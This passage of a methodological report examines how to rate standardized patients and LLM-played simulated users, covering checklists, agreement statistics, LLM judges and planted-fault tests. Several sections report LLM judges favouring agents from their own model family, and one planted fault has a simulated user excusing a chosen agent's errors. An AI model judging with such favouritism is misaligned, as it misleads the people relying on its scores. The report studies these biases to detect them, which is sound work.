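|---|---|---|---|
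| SP 1 | 58% | 93% | 91% |
| SP 2 | 40% | 87% | 84% |
| SP 3 | 54% | 96% | 95% |
| SP 4 | 52% | 94% | 93% |

The published percentages also use 48 observations per SP, although nine items in six encounters make 54. The two corrected columns start from 54.

The last column leaves out two of the six encounters on each of the five items, in case the recordings were too unclear for the physicians to tell whether the SP volunteered anything. The published p-values for these items can be reproduced only if all six encounters count for every SP, so the researchers evidently treated them all as observed. Either way, SP 1 falls from first to third, and SP 2 remains last because of her facial expression.

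Baig and colleagues describe accuracy as lowest at this station and contrast their results with an earlier study by Tamblyn and colleagues, in which SPs were about 93% accurate. When the items that describe faults are reverse-scored, the four memory-loss SPs also average 93%. The exact match is a coincidence, since the studies used different items, but most of the apparent shortfall at this station came from adding up the marks incorrectly.

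An SP who sat in silence would earn 30 of the 54 marks in the corrected total, because she would never volunteer anything. Poor acting can therefore still earn a high total if many items are easy to pass, which is a good reason to report restraint, facts and emotion separately.

A "not done" can also mean that the SP had no chance to do something. At the contraception station, two of the four SPs were never rated even "yes, but" for portraying the girl's relationship with her boyfriend, or for discussing her fear that her mother would find out. They may have acted these parts badly, or the candidates may never have raised the subject, in which case an SP who has learned to wait for questions would have been right to say nothing. Raters therefore need a way to record "no occasion".

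### Can the scale register too much emotion?

In the chest-pain case, the patient should sound anxious because he fears a heart attack. An SP who sounds slightly anxious earns a "yes", and so might one who sounds terrified. The woman with the ectopic pregnancy should scream when the doctor presses deeply on her abdomen and lets go, but the item sets no limit on how loud or long the scream should be.

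Other items require an "appropriate" tone or expression, so a physician can mark down an SP who overacts, but an SP who shows too little emotion gets the same mark. SP 1 in the chest-pain case earned "yes, but" for his anxious tone in all six encounters. His trainer would know that something was wrong but not whether to ask for more anxiety or less. Even the item that has the daughter cry "once or twice", which sets both a minimum and a maximum, doesn't show whether an SP cried too little or too much.

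This may matter less for SPs if they mostly err in one direction. *Quality in Standardized Patient Training and Delivery* (Uzelli Yılmaz, Last and colleagues, 2022) reviews 138 feedback forms that trainers and instructors at a large Canadian university completed over six years. In the comments it quotes, nearly all complaints about the strength of an emotion are that it was too weak. One SP said "I'm angry" several times in the same soft voice. Another should have seemed more tense and insecure, and a third lacked the confrontational attitude in the script. These are selected examples, so they can't show how common each error is, but they do suggest why a scale that only measures whether an emotion is present has seemed adequate.

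Simulated users can show too much emotion or too little. Llama 3-70b, playing a customer, wrote sobs between asterisks, while GPT-5-mini showed less emotion than people when prompted to act frustrated. A rater using a scale that only penalizes too little emotion might give the sobbing customer full marks for distress.

The numerical scores on the same forms were much less useful than the comments. On a scale from 1, "needs to be retrained", to 5, "excellent", trainers gave SPs an average of 4.84 for knowledge of the case, 4.86 for appropriate responses and 4.71 for affect. Uzelli Yılmaz and colleagues conclude that the individual problems described in the comments didn't show up in the scores. A trainer who wrote that an SP "gave out case information far too easily", for example, had identified something to correct.

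### Other instruments for standardized patients

The best-known general instruments are the Maastricht Assessment of Simulated Patients, published in 2004, and the Nijmegen Evaluation of the Simulated Patient, published in 2013. According to *A study on the standard setting, validity, and reliability*, which presents a newer rating scale for students to use, work on both began with structured interviews with students, tutors, doctors, psychologists and SP specialists about what distinguishes good SPs from poor ones. Both cover the SP's acting and the feedback the SP gives the student afterwards.

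General items can apply to many cases but don't specify what a particular patient should do. They may also fit one school better than another. *Validity evidence and reliability of a simulated patient feedback instrument* gives the example of a Maastricht item about whether the SP left the room before giving feedback, which is irrelevant where SPs stay in the room. Another school simplified the wording and removed items it didn't need. Its version, described in *Training simulated patients*, has ten items on authenticity, ten on feedback and an overall score out of 10.

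The cancer pain study by Elias and colleagues used a more specific instrument for its unannounced SPs, a 100-point role fidelity form covering facts, voice, emotion and nonverbal signs of pain. SPs had to score above 90% in training, and the trainers aimed to keep them at 90% or higher during the study.

A threshold like this makes the standard explicit, but its effect depends on how the form divides the points. If the facts carried 80 points and emotion 20, an SP with perfect facts could lose half the emotion points and still score 90. A separate minimum for each part would prevent this. Putting the ideal in the middle of the emotion scale would also help, because the rater could then mark an SP as too distressed.

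*Assessment of simulated participant professional performance in health professional education*, a 2026 scoping review by León-Ariza, Ríos-Villarreal and colleagues, found 52 studies published since 1990 that dealt with assessing SPs, though three-quarters of them were mainly about something else. Rating scales were the most common tool, used in 29% of studies. The tools mostly covered realism and communication, and less often whether the SP kept to the case.

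According to the review's abstract, 40% of the tools had been formally validated, meaning tested for whether they measure what they should. In the results, however, the table adds up to 50% of studies with validated tools, while the text says that 75% of studies reported no data on validity or reliability. Some studies may have reported no data of their own because they used tools that others had validated, but the review doesn't reconcile the figures. Even if the 50% figure is right, half of the studies used unvalidated tools, so designers of simulated users have few established tools to borrow.

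### Forms for patients played by language models

Researchers who use language models to play patients have mostly written their own scoring forms. *PatientHub* (2026), a software framework for building such patients, notes that scoring criteria and procedures differ between studies. The people using the forms also differ from those who assess SPs. *Embracing the Future of Medical Education With Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patients* reviewed 23 studies in which 398 participants tried out these patients, including 285 medical students and only two medical educators.

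*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) includes one of the closest equivalents to an SP checklist, a form for scoring simulated mental-health patients. The form has eight ratings from 1 to 5, an overall authenticity rating and five error flags. The researchers used it to compare two ways of giving GPT-5.6 Terra a role. The model received either the original clinical case or a profile that specified how readily the patient would reveal each fact, much like the four levels in Petra Schönfeldt's script.

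Two psychology experts interviewed both versions of 30 patients without knowing which was which. They did not see the source case until afterwards, when they scored the performance.

| Measure | Original case | Detailed profile |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight ratings | 3.83 | 4.50 |
| Overall authenticity | 3.47 | 4.50 |
| Interviews with any error | 16 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Revealed too much | 11 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
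| Artificial expression | 12 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Unsupported clinical facts | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

The error flags are more useful than the averages because each one identifies a fault that a designer can correct. By the flags, the model rarely invented clinical facts in the original cases, and its main problems were how it spoke and how much it revealed. But "artificial expression" has the same weakness as "yes, but", since a patient could sound artificial by being too dramatic or too flat. Mohammadi and colleagues also note that no one has validated the form.

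Cook, Overgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models*, had three physicians rate 60 conversations with patients played by older GPT models. Overall authenticity averaged 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 6. The physicians also chose from a list of features that made each conversation less authentic, which identified specific flaws that the average doesn't show. They marked the patient as wordy or using unusual vocabulary in 52% of their assessments, too agreeable in 31%, and too easily convinced by the doctor in 19%. In 18%, the patient didn't react badly enough when the doctor performed poorly.

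Cook and colleagues also tested whether physicians could recognize the assigned character from the conversation. Each simulated patient had particular preferences, such as avoiding tests or saving money, and the physicians judged these without knowing what the prompt had specified. With the stronger model, their judgments matched the intended preferences in 20 to 47 of 48 conversations, depending on the preference and the rater. This is a good way to detect a missing trait, but it can't detect an exaggerated one, because exaggeration makes a trait easier to recognize, as when an anxious patient demands a scan in every sentence.

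Strength is the main concern of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt*, who simulate patients with problems such as poor memory or attention. They cite the Maastricht scale among the precedents for their evaluation. Like TraitBasis, their method adds a direction to the model's activations, but it controls severity by changing how often it does so:

h′ₜ = hₜ + zₜ · v, where zₜ = 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise

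Here hₜ is the model's activations as it writes word or word fragment t, v is the direction for the impairment, and s is the severity setting, from 0 to 1. At 0.2, about one in five words gets the push. The researchers found that raising s increased the severity of the impairment more reliably than the alternatives they tested. They caution that s does not correspond directly to scores on clinical tests of memory and thinking. A rater could therefore confirm that 0.6 looks worse than 0.3, but would need data from real patients to know which setting resembles mild impairment.

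### Counting a simulated customer's behavior

A program can count many things in every message of a text chat, although the chat has no facial expression or tone of voice. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou and colleagues' comparison of simulated customers with people, defines about 18 such measures, many of which have a rough counterpart on an SP's checklist.

| Part of an SP's portrayal | Measures for a simulated customer |
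|---|---|
| Opening statement | Number of words in the first message |
| Giving information only when asked | Share of all the customer's words in the first two messages; order numbers, email addresses and similar details per message |
| Tone | Share of messages with polite, uncertain or very certain words; share with three words or fewer |
| Emotion | Share of messages with words such as "annoyed", or accusations such as "useless" |
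| Response to the other person | Share of messages that object, ask for clarification or change strategy |
| Staying in role | Share of conversations in which the customer talks like an agent, for example "how may I help" |

None of these measures covers the facts of the case. A simulated customer could ask for the wrong refund in a human style and still score well, so a portrayal checklist also needs items on whether the simulator gets the facts right.

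Zhou and colleagues compare each measure with the human figure by using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

score = 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

M is the simulator's figure and H is the human figure. The score is 100 if they are equal and 0 if only one of them is zero.

If people express uncertainty in 6% of their messages, a simulator that does so in 13% scores 2 × 6 / 19 × 100, or 63.2, and one that does so in 2.8% scores 2 × 2.8 / 8.8 × 100, or 63.6. The scores are almost identical, although the first simulator expresses uncertainty more than twice as often as people and the second less than half as often. The formula depends only on the ratio of the larger figure to the smaller one, so the score doesn't show whether a simulator expresses uncertainty too often or too rarely.

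The 6% and 13% come from the test of GPT-5-mini with a persona prompt. Other behaviors in that test show how misleading the formula's scores would be on their own.

| Behavior | People (%) | GPT-5-mini with persona prompt (%) | Score | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 11.0 | 28.0 | 56 | Too much |
| Uncertainty | 6.0 | 13.0 | 63 | Too much |
| Changing strategy | 12.0 | 6.0 | 67 | Too little |
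| Emotion | 1.3 | 0.7 | 70 | Too little |

A designer who saw only the emotion score of 70, and knew that simulators tend to overact, might tone down a customer who already showed too little emotion. Printing M and H beside the score prevents this mistake.

Another problem is that a small difference in a rare behavior can produce a very low score. With the standard prompt, GPT-5-mini never asked for clarification, while people did so in 0.8% of their messages. This gives a score of 0, the lowest possible. Politeness scores 40, even though the simulator's rate was four times the human rate.

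Zhou and colleagues average the scores within four groups: communication style, information, clarification and reaction to errors. They then combine these with two other measures into the User-Sim Index:

index = (style + information + clarification + reaction + outcome + ratings) / 6

"Outcome" measures how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people. "Ratings" measures how closely the simulated customer's evaluation of the agent matches that of the human participants. The Maastricht and Nijmegen instruments similarly assess an SP's feedback as well as the acting. Simulated customers do badly on ratings too. GPT-5.1, for example, rated the agent as far more humanlike than people did.

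The index is useful for a quick comparison. Separate groups of people score 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best of the 31 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0. The index is less useful for correcting a model's portrayal. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini score almost the same, 71.2 and 71.5, but GPT-4o is ten points closer to people in how it gives information and about eight points further from them in clarification. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the parts separately.

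The measures are also averages over many conversations. If 5% of all messages contain angry words, every customer may have been slightly angry once, or a few may have been furious throughout. An SP checklist avoids this ambiguity because the rater scores one performance at a time, and a checklist for simulators can likewise score each conversation separately.

### A two-sided checklist

In the earlier example, a customer wants to return a dress because the wedding is off. Suppose 40 people play her in a chat with the same agent. For each checklist item, the designer ranks the 40 results and drops the two lowest and the two highest. The remaining results give the range for ordinary people, and anything below or above it counts as too little or too much. If the shop has enough chat records from customers in her position, they would be a better source than role-players.

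The numbers in this draft are invented to show the format.

| Item | Too little | In range | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the opening message | 3 or fewer | 4–30 | 31 or more |
| Details given before the agent asks | Not possible | 0–2 | 3 or more |
| Messages with polite words | Not possible | 0–3 | 4 or more |
| Messages that mention her distress | Not possible | 0–2 | 3 or more |
| Strength of her distress when she shows it, from 1 to 5 | Not possible | 1–3 | 4–5 |
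| Objections after the agent makes a mistake or refuses | None | 1–3 | 4 or more |
| Refusals before she gives up | 1 | 2–3 | 4 or more |

A program could count most of these, but a person would have to judge how strong her distress is, using real messages as examples of each level, as SP trainers do with their anger scale. The rater marks the facts right or wrong on a separate list, which covers the order number, the refund method, and whether she invented anything. If the agent never refuses or makes a mistake, the rater marks the last two items "no occasion" instead of "too little".

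On every checklist item, the good result is "in range", so a fault can't be counted as a success. The checklist has no overall percentage because a customer who is too polite and one who is too angry need opposite corrections.

A designer shouldn't require every conversation to be in range on every item. A range with two limits leaves out at most four of the 40 people, and a range with only an upper limit leaves out at most two. If the seven items were independent, up to about 40% of people could fall outside at least one range. To find a reasonable standard, the designer can score a new group of people with the same checklist and see how often they fall outside the ranges.

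The opposite mistake is to accept a simulator because each of its conversations falls within the human range. Suppose again that 70% of people never mention their distress, 20% mention it once and 10% twice. The range is 0 to 2, so a simulated customer who mentions it twice in every conversation always passes, even though people average 0.4 mentions. A simulated customer who never mentions it also always passes, although 30% of people do. The designer can catch both problems by comparing the shares of simulated and human conversations that have no mentions, one, two, or more than two.

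## Checking the raters and the measures

Even a good checklist can give misleading results if raters apply it differently or all overlook the same fault. Agreement statistics can reveal the first problem but not the second.

### Four statistics and their limits

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of marks on which two raters agree. In the OSCE study by Baig and colleagues, the two physicians who scored the recordings agreed 85% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Two raters who each marked "yes" at random nine times out of ten would agree 82% of the time.

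Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the raters would agree by chance if each used every mark as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The physicians' kappas ranged from 0.80 to 0.89 across the four cases, which is very good.

However, these kappas don't fit the 85%. The physicians chose from three marks. If both used each mark a third of the time, they would agree by chance 33% of the time, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.78. Uneven use of the marks would usually lower it further. The kappas and the 85% therefore probably cover different sets of marks. One set may leave out unclear recordings, since Baig and colleagues report that the physicians disagreed only when the sound or picture was poor or the SP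 wasn't facing the camera.

Kappa is also not very useful when almost every performance earns the same mark. In the memory-loss case, all four SPs earned a "yes" for seeming "worried but composed" in all 24 recordings. If both physicians marked "yes" every time, observed and expected agreement are both 1, so kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. The physicians never saw a failure on this item, so we don't know whether they would have noticed one.

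For ratings on a numerical scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from differences between performances:

ICC = performance variance / (performance variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Some versions of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) leave out rater variance, which matters when judging exaggeration. Suppose one rater scores the distress in three performances as 1, 2 and 3, and another scores the same performances as 3, 4 and 5. Without rater variance, the ICC is 1, because the raters agree on the order and the gaps. Including rater variance lowers it to 0.33. A trainer needs the lower figure, because the raters disagree about whether the most distressed patient is a 3 or a 5.

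The ICC also depends on how much the performances differ. Adding a few wildly overacted ones raises it, even if the raters are no better at telling a 3 from a 4.

Cronbach's alpha, by contrast, doesn't compare raters at all. It measures whether the items on a checklist rise and fall together:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

where k is the number of items. If the items vary independently, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. Alpha is high when an SP who does well on one item tends to do well on the others.

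In the OSCE study, alpha was 0.74 for the chest-pain case, 0.56 for contraception, 0.41 for memory loss and 0.40 for ectopic pregnancy. Researchers often look for an alpha of at least 0.7. Baig and colleagues blame the two lowest alphas on camera angles, which they think made the physicians' scores inconsistent. But the two physicians had a kappa of at least 0.80 in every case, so disagreement between them is unlikely to explain the low alphas.

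The checklists themselves better explain the low alpha. Five of the nine memory-loss items describe faults, so a good SP gets high marks on some items and low marks on others. Three more items had the same result in every recording, so they couldn't correlate with the rest. Accurate facts and an accurate facial expression also need not go together, since an SP can know the case perfectly and look bored. A low alpha may therefore be a reason to report the parts separately, not a sign of poor rating. A high alpha can also be misleading. If every item gave marks for strong emotion, alpha could be excellent even though the most overacted performance would score highest.

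### Agreeing and still missing the fault

Raters can miss the same fault because they lack the same evidence. If the camera is behind the SP, two physicians may both miss that her expression is wrong. Raters can also miss a fault because the checklist doesn't cover it. For example, the chest-pain item on anxiety sets no upper limit, so it doesn't flag excessive anxiety.

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, found that raters agreed closely on which conversations were satisfying, but their ratings did not predict whether the agent had completed the task. Three people rated 150 conversations between AI agents and simulated customers. Their agreement was 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, unlike Cronbach's, compares raters. The agent failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying and in 57.3% of all 150. Among the conversations with agents that the researchers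 had deliberately impaired, the one rated highest, at 4.6 out of 7, broke off in the middle of the task.

LLM judges did better with more evidence and a more relevant question. In a larger set, agents failed 40.2% of tasks. When a judge saw only what a customer would see and rated how the conversation felt, 32.7% of the conversations it approved were failures. The share was 20.0% for a judge that also saw the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, and considered whether the agent had solved the problem. Similarly, a rater who hasn't read the case can judge whether a simulated customer is believable, but not whether she matches the customer described in the case.

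### Training raters on samples

SP programs train raters on sample performances to give them a common standard. In the OSCE study, the physicians practiced with each station's checklist on recordings that weren't part of the study. Baig and colleagues don't report how much this improved the physicians' agreement.

Dreimüller, Schenkel and colleagues (2019), in *Development of a checklist for evaluating psychiatric reports*, measured the change in rater agreement on a related task, scoring medical students' written reports of psychiatric interviews. Two doctors who had helped develop the checklist first scored five sample reports. Five interns and two research assistants then scored the same reports and discussed the results. The researchers considered it acceptable for them to match the doctors on 80% of items. The ICC rose from 0.82 for the first report to 0.96 for the fifth. The hardest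 items were those that left the most to the rater's judgment, such as whether a report was coherent, but scoring on these also improved with discussion.

The study had no comparison group that scored the reports without discussing them, so practice or an easier fifth report could explain part of the rise. The trainees were also learning to match two particular doctors, so they would have learned to miss whatever those doctors missed. The choice of practice samples therefore matters when training raters to judge portrayal, because raters who practice only on flat or accurate performances may never learn where overacting begins.

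Many programs don't check their raters, or don't publish the results. León-Ariza and colleagues found inter-rater reliability assessments in only 13 of the 52 studies they reviewed.

### Calculating kappa for an LLM judge

A language model can also be the rater. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, GPT-5 judged whether human participants had played their customer roles well enough. It read the instructions, the conversation and the participant's survey answers, then gave a score from 0 to 100, with 80 as the pass mark. The researchers kept only the conversations that passed and used them as the human reference for 31 simulators. To check GPT-5, one of them independently labeled 51 conversations.

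| | Researcher: fail | Researcher: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: fail | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| GPT-5: pass | 2 | 34 | 36 |
| Total | 11 | 40 | 51 |

GPT-5 and the researcher agreed on 9 + 34 = 43 conversations, so observed agreement is 43/51, or 0.84. The chance that both would fail a conversation at random is 15/51 × 11/51, or 0.063. The chance that both would pass it is 36/51 × 40/51, or 0.554. Together these give an expected agreement of 0.62. Using unrounded values,

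κ = (0.843 − 0.617) / (1 − 0.617) = 0.59

A judge that passed everyone would have agreed with the researcher 78% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. GPT-5 is clearly better, though with only 51 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for its kappa is about 0.33 to 0.85.

The study emphasizes that 34 of the 36 conversations GPT-5 accepted were good, so few poor performances entered the reference. But GPT-5 also rejected six of the 40 good ones, or 15%. Losing six at random would only make the reference smaller, but if the six had something in common, losing them would also skew it. For example, if GPT-5 rejected people who showed less emotion than their instructions suggested, the remaining participants would be more emotional than people usually are in this role, and an overacting simulator would look closer to normal. Similarly, if it rejected people for being curt, the reference would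 be too polite.

The study doesn't describe the six. A designer who uses such a judge can have someone reread every rejected conversation, and can calculate the human figures with and without them.

*PersonaEval* (2025) tested whether LLM judges of role-play could tell from a dialogue which character was speaking, since a judge that can't do this is unlikely to judge the portrayal well. It concluded that the judges of the time were not yet reliable enough, and that reasoning ability helped more than training on role-play. Those models are now more than a year old, so a designer should test the current judge rather than assume that it is still unreliable or that it has improved.

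### Planting known faults

A more direct way to check a measure is to plant a fault in a performance and see whether the score falls. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested measures of simulated users this way, including the index from a different team's study, which compared simulators with 451 people.

The researchers started with real sessions in which people worked with an AI agent on web apps, games, documents and similar projects. For each session, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a profile of the user's goal, requirements, manner and reasons for stopping. GPT-5.6 Terra then played this user with a newly assigned agent, starting from the real user's first message. To create a faulty version of each replay, the researchers changed one part of the simulator's setup and ran the session again with the same agent.

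The table shows the ten faults and which of three earlier evaluation suites detected them. SimulatorArena compares simulated users with the real people they represent, VISTA checks whether simulated users are consistent with their descriptions, and SWE-Together focuses on whether they preserve what real developers asked for.

| Planted fault | Change to the simulated user | Detected by |
|---|---|---|
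| Favoritism | Excuses the errors of one chosen agent | None |
| Fixed dissatisfaction | Treats annoyance with the original agent as a permanent trait | All three |
| Approving broken work | Accepts results with errors or missing parts | SimulatorArena |
| Stopping early | Has at most half as many turns as the real user | SWE-Together |
| Telling all at once | States every requirement in the first two messages | All three |
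| Wrong goal | Steers the agent toward a different product | VISTA |
| Missing requirements | Has no list of requirements to enforce | SWE-Together |
| Different style | Writes, for example, like a bureaucrat | SimulatorArena, SWE-Together |
| Helping to debug | Diagnoses errors and proposes fixes | All three |
| Different language | Switches language after the first message | SimulatorArena, VISTA |

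SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, and VISTA detected five. The behavioral part of the User-Sim Index, from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, detected none. The researchers' own suite detected all ten. It checks whether simulated users rank agents as real users do, whether as a group they behave like real users, and whether each one keeps the original person's goal, requirements and manner.

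#### What counts as detection

For a measure that scores individual conversations, the researchers calculated

average drop = average of (normal replay's score − faulty replay's score)

The measure detects a fault if the 95% confidence interval for this drop lies entirely above zero. For measures of a whole group, the researchers drew 200 samples of 100 sessions each and required the 2.5th percentile of the drops to be above zero, so the normal group had to score higher in nearly every sample. A suite detects a fault if any of its measures does.

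This rule favors suites with many measures. The new suite has eight main measures, while the User-Sim Index had one score. If each measure had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm and the eight were independent, the suite would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. The index did react to some faults. It scored the normal group above the group with altered styles in 91% of draws, which wasn't enough to meet the rule. Its developers had tried it only on customer service, and they caution that their findings may not extend to coding.

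Most of the new suite's results are too clear to be false alarms. But the same researchers chose the faults and designed the suite, partly in response to what the older suites had missed, so faults planted by another team would be a harder test.

A suite can also detect a fault and still give it a higher overall score. When the simulated user approved broken work, SimulatorArena's score for writing style fell slightly, which counts as detection, but its combined score usually rose. The normal replay had the better combined score in only 34% of pairs, counting ties as half, so a designer who chose simulators by that score would tend to choose ones with the fault.

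#### Filtering out faulty conversations

A small average drop is little help to a designer who wants to discard bad conversations. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested this use by setting a pass mark that let through only 5% of faulty replays. They combined five of the faults: wrong goal, missing requirements, different style, different language and helping to debug. At that pass mark, the new suite's best measure kept 10% of the normal replays, compared with 5% or 6% for the older suites and 5% for random selection.

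When the researchers used the real users' conversations instead of normal replays, the new measure kept 68% and the best older one 28%. Since most normal replays failed, much of this success probably came from distinguishing people from language models rather than detecting the planted faults.

Filtering worked better on groups of conversations, but only when the fault was common. When the simulated user favored an agent in all of that agent's conversations, the new suite kept 98% of normal groups and let through 5% of faulty ones. When only one conversation in ten had the fault, it kept 4% of normal groups.

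Making the simulator stop early was a fault, but it even improved the score, because the normal simulator's conversations were longer than real users' and stopping early brought them closer to the real length. Exaggeration could go undetected in the same way. A model that is too polite by default might match the human average for politeness when told to be furious, even though none of its individual conversations resembled a real customer's.

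#### The missing fault

None of the ten faults exaggerates a user's real traits. The closest is fixed dissatisfaction, in which the simulated user keeps demanding corrections even when the new agent's work is good. All three older suites detected it, and SWE-Together's count of the user's corrections was especially sensitive to it. But a simulated customer who complains at the right moments but too strongly could leave that count unchanged. The new suite might also miss this, because it assesses style by comparing written profiles of the real and simulated users. Both profiles could describe the user as informal and frustrated even if the simulated user is much more so.

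Human raters did little better than guessing when they tried to pick the faulty replay in each pair. Their accuracy was 0.56, counting "unsure" as half right. They also tended to agree more where they were less accurate. For missing requirements, the two raters gave the same answer for 75% of pairs, but their accuracy was only 0.53, so their high agreement is a poor reason to trust them. For a change of language, they agreed on 10% of pairs and their accuracy was 0.68. Part of this pattern may arise because two "unsure" answers count as agreement.

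### One model family in several roles

LLM judges may share blind spots with the models they judge. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) used four judges to score agents that handled complaints. Each judge favored agents from its own model family the most. This preference was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, and much smaller for GPT-5. Bodhwani and colleagues also found such a preference, of 0.75 points on a 7-point scale.

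A common precaution is to use different model families for the simulated user, the judge and the model being evaluated. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a conversation benchmark, makes this a rule but doesn't fully follow it. Gemini 3.1 Pro is both the simulated user and the main judge, and Gemini models are among the 17 being evaluated. The researchers repeated the scoring with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a check, but that model is also one of the 17.

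Changing the judge can't remove a bias that comes from the simulated user, because the user's messages are already in the transcript. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, therefore replaced the Claude model that played both the user and the judge and ran the conversations again. Claude Opus 4.6 remained the best agent with either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 in both roles. With GPT-5.4 in both roles, the GPT-5.4 agent lost 13.1 points and the other two agents lost an average of 25.0, which fits favoritism toward a model's own family. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles, the Gemini agent lost 7.9 points and the others lost 5.2 each, which doesn't fit that explanation. Because both roles changed at once, the experiment can't distinguish a lenient judge from an easier simulated user. New conversations with only one role changed at a time would separate the two effects.

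In the planted-fault study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the profiles and labeled users' reactions. Of the six simulators compared, one based on Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall score, 70, followed by SimulatorArena's GPT-5-mini simulator at 69. A slight preference for models from the same family could account for a one-point lead. But GPT-5.6 Terra scored 84 for keeping to the individual user's goal, requirements and manner, against Sonnet 5's 83, so any such preference was too weak to put Claude first on every measure. The profile study by Zhu and colleagues is more open to this bias because it used GPT-4o in every role.

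Most of this evidence concerns how judges score agents. No one has tested whether a judge also scores overacting leniently when the simulated user comes from its own model family. It plausibly could, because a model that would write "I'm begging you" in the same situation may rate the line as natural.

### A test for exaggeration

A designer can adapt the planted-fault method to test whether raters notice when a simulated user shows too much or too little emotion. For example, the agent might at first wrongly refuse the customer returning a dress. If most people object at least once in that situation, a simulated customer can underreact as well as overreact.

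1. **Collect 60 conversations in which people play the customer.** Real chat records would be better if the shop has enough of them. Starting with a model's normal performance would build its habits into the standard.

2. **Alter 40 of them at random.** A writer makes the customer's reaction weaker in 20 and stronger in another 20, without changing the facts or the agent's messages. The writer also rewords a neutral line in the remaining 20, so that raters can't simply look for signs of editing. The reply to the refusal might look like this:

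   | Version | Customer's reply |
   |---|---|
   | Underacted | "Okay, no problem. Thanks for checking!" |
   | Normal | "That's not what your website says. Can you look again?" |
   | Overacted | "Please, I'm begging you. I can't take any more of this." |

Some changes should be milder than these, because almost anyone can recognize an extreme version. Messages in the three sets should also be similar in length, or raters could use length as a clue.

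3. **Mix the conversations and hide the versions.** Human raters and LLM judges from at least two families read the same role and mark each customer's reaction as "too little", "in range" or "too much". The conversations should not be the ones used to train the raters.

4. **Compare the marks with the known versions.** Here is an invented result for one rater:

   | Version | Too little | In range | Too much |
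   |---|---|---|---|
   | Underacted | 6 | 14 | 0 |
   | Normal | 1 | 18 | 1 |
   | Overacted | 0 | 3 | 17 |

This rater notices most overacting but accepts 14 of the 20 customers who gave in too easily. If a second rater had the same habit, kappa could be high even though both raters missed the same cases. The estimates are also rough with 20 conversations per version. For 17 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%.

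5. **Check each LLM judge against its own family.** Models from both families can write additional overacted versions of the same conversations, and a person can match them for strength. If each judge accepts more of its own family's versions, the designer should use a judge from a different family than the simulator, or rely on human raters.

6. **Give the automatic measures the same conversations.** A count of angry words should rise from the underacted set to the overacted one. The designer should then mix two overacted conversations with 18 normal ones, because a measure that reacts only when every customer is hysterical will miss a simulator that overacts one time in ten.

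If the raters fail, the designer can retrain them with more examples at the level they misjudged. The next test needs new conversations, since the raters may remember the old ones.

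## Monitoring the portrayal in use and its effect on scores

An SP or a simulator that passes every check before an evaluation can still change once the evaluation begins. Drift is a change in portrayal over turns, sessions or days while the role stays the same. Hill and colleagues, whose study Yauger and colleagues reviewed, distinguish reproducibility (one SP's consistency from student to student) from replicability (the consistency of several SPs in the same scenario). Drift is a loss of reproducibility. People may drift because they tire, and a language model's behavior can change as a conversation grows longer or when it interacts with a different agent.

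### Accuracy over an examination day

Tamblyn (1989), in *The Use of Standardized Patients in the Measurement of Clinical Competence*, made the first systematic test of whether standardized patients were in fact standardized. The University of Manitoba and Southern Illinois University jointly examined senior medical students in 1987 and 1988. For each case, faculty members listed the important features of the real patient, and a trained rater checked recorded encounters against the list:

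accuracy = features presented correctly / features the student gave the SP a chance to present × 100

In 839 encounters, only 13 of 89 SPs reproduced their case without error, although average accuracy was about 93%. These figures are compatible because an SP who gets one detail wrong in one encounter is no longer perfect but hardly lowers the average. Baig and colleagues cite accuracies from this research of 93.5% for the patient's history and 79.4% for physical findings.

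These scores reveal little about exaggeration. Of the 250 features in the first set of 15 cases, 228 concerned the patient's history, eight the physical examination and 14 the patient's affect. An SP who portrayed every history and examination feature correctly but spoke in a hysterical voice could have scored about 94%. Raters also scored unclear responses in the SP's favor.

Baig and colleagues report that Tamblyn's research group found accuracy was worst at the start of the day, improved by the fourth to sixth encounter, and declined again after the seventh to tenth. This looks like warming up and then tiring. Baig and colleagues found no effect of time in their own examination.

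The later study could have missed a modest decline, because each SP contributed only one encounter from each of six points in the day, and on many items nearly every SP earned the same mark throughout. The two studies also measured different things, since Tamblyn's checklists were mostly about facts and the later ones gave more weight to voice and expression. A practice encounter before the first candidate arrives would be an easy precaution either way.

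### How programs watch their SPs

Baig and colleagues recommend constant monitoring during the examination. Programs do monitor SPs, but often lightly. At the Canadian university that Uzelli Yılmaz and colleagues studied, four trainers look after more than 200 SPs, who support about 10,000 hours of teaching and testing a year. The trainers go through the written feedback forms with each SP. One trainer reported that an SP needed a follow-up conversation after giving the patient a home "drastically different" from the one in the case.

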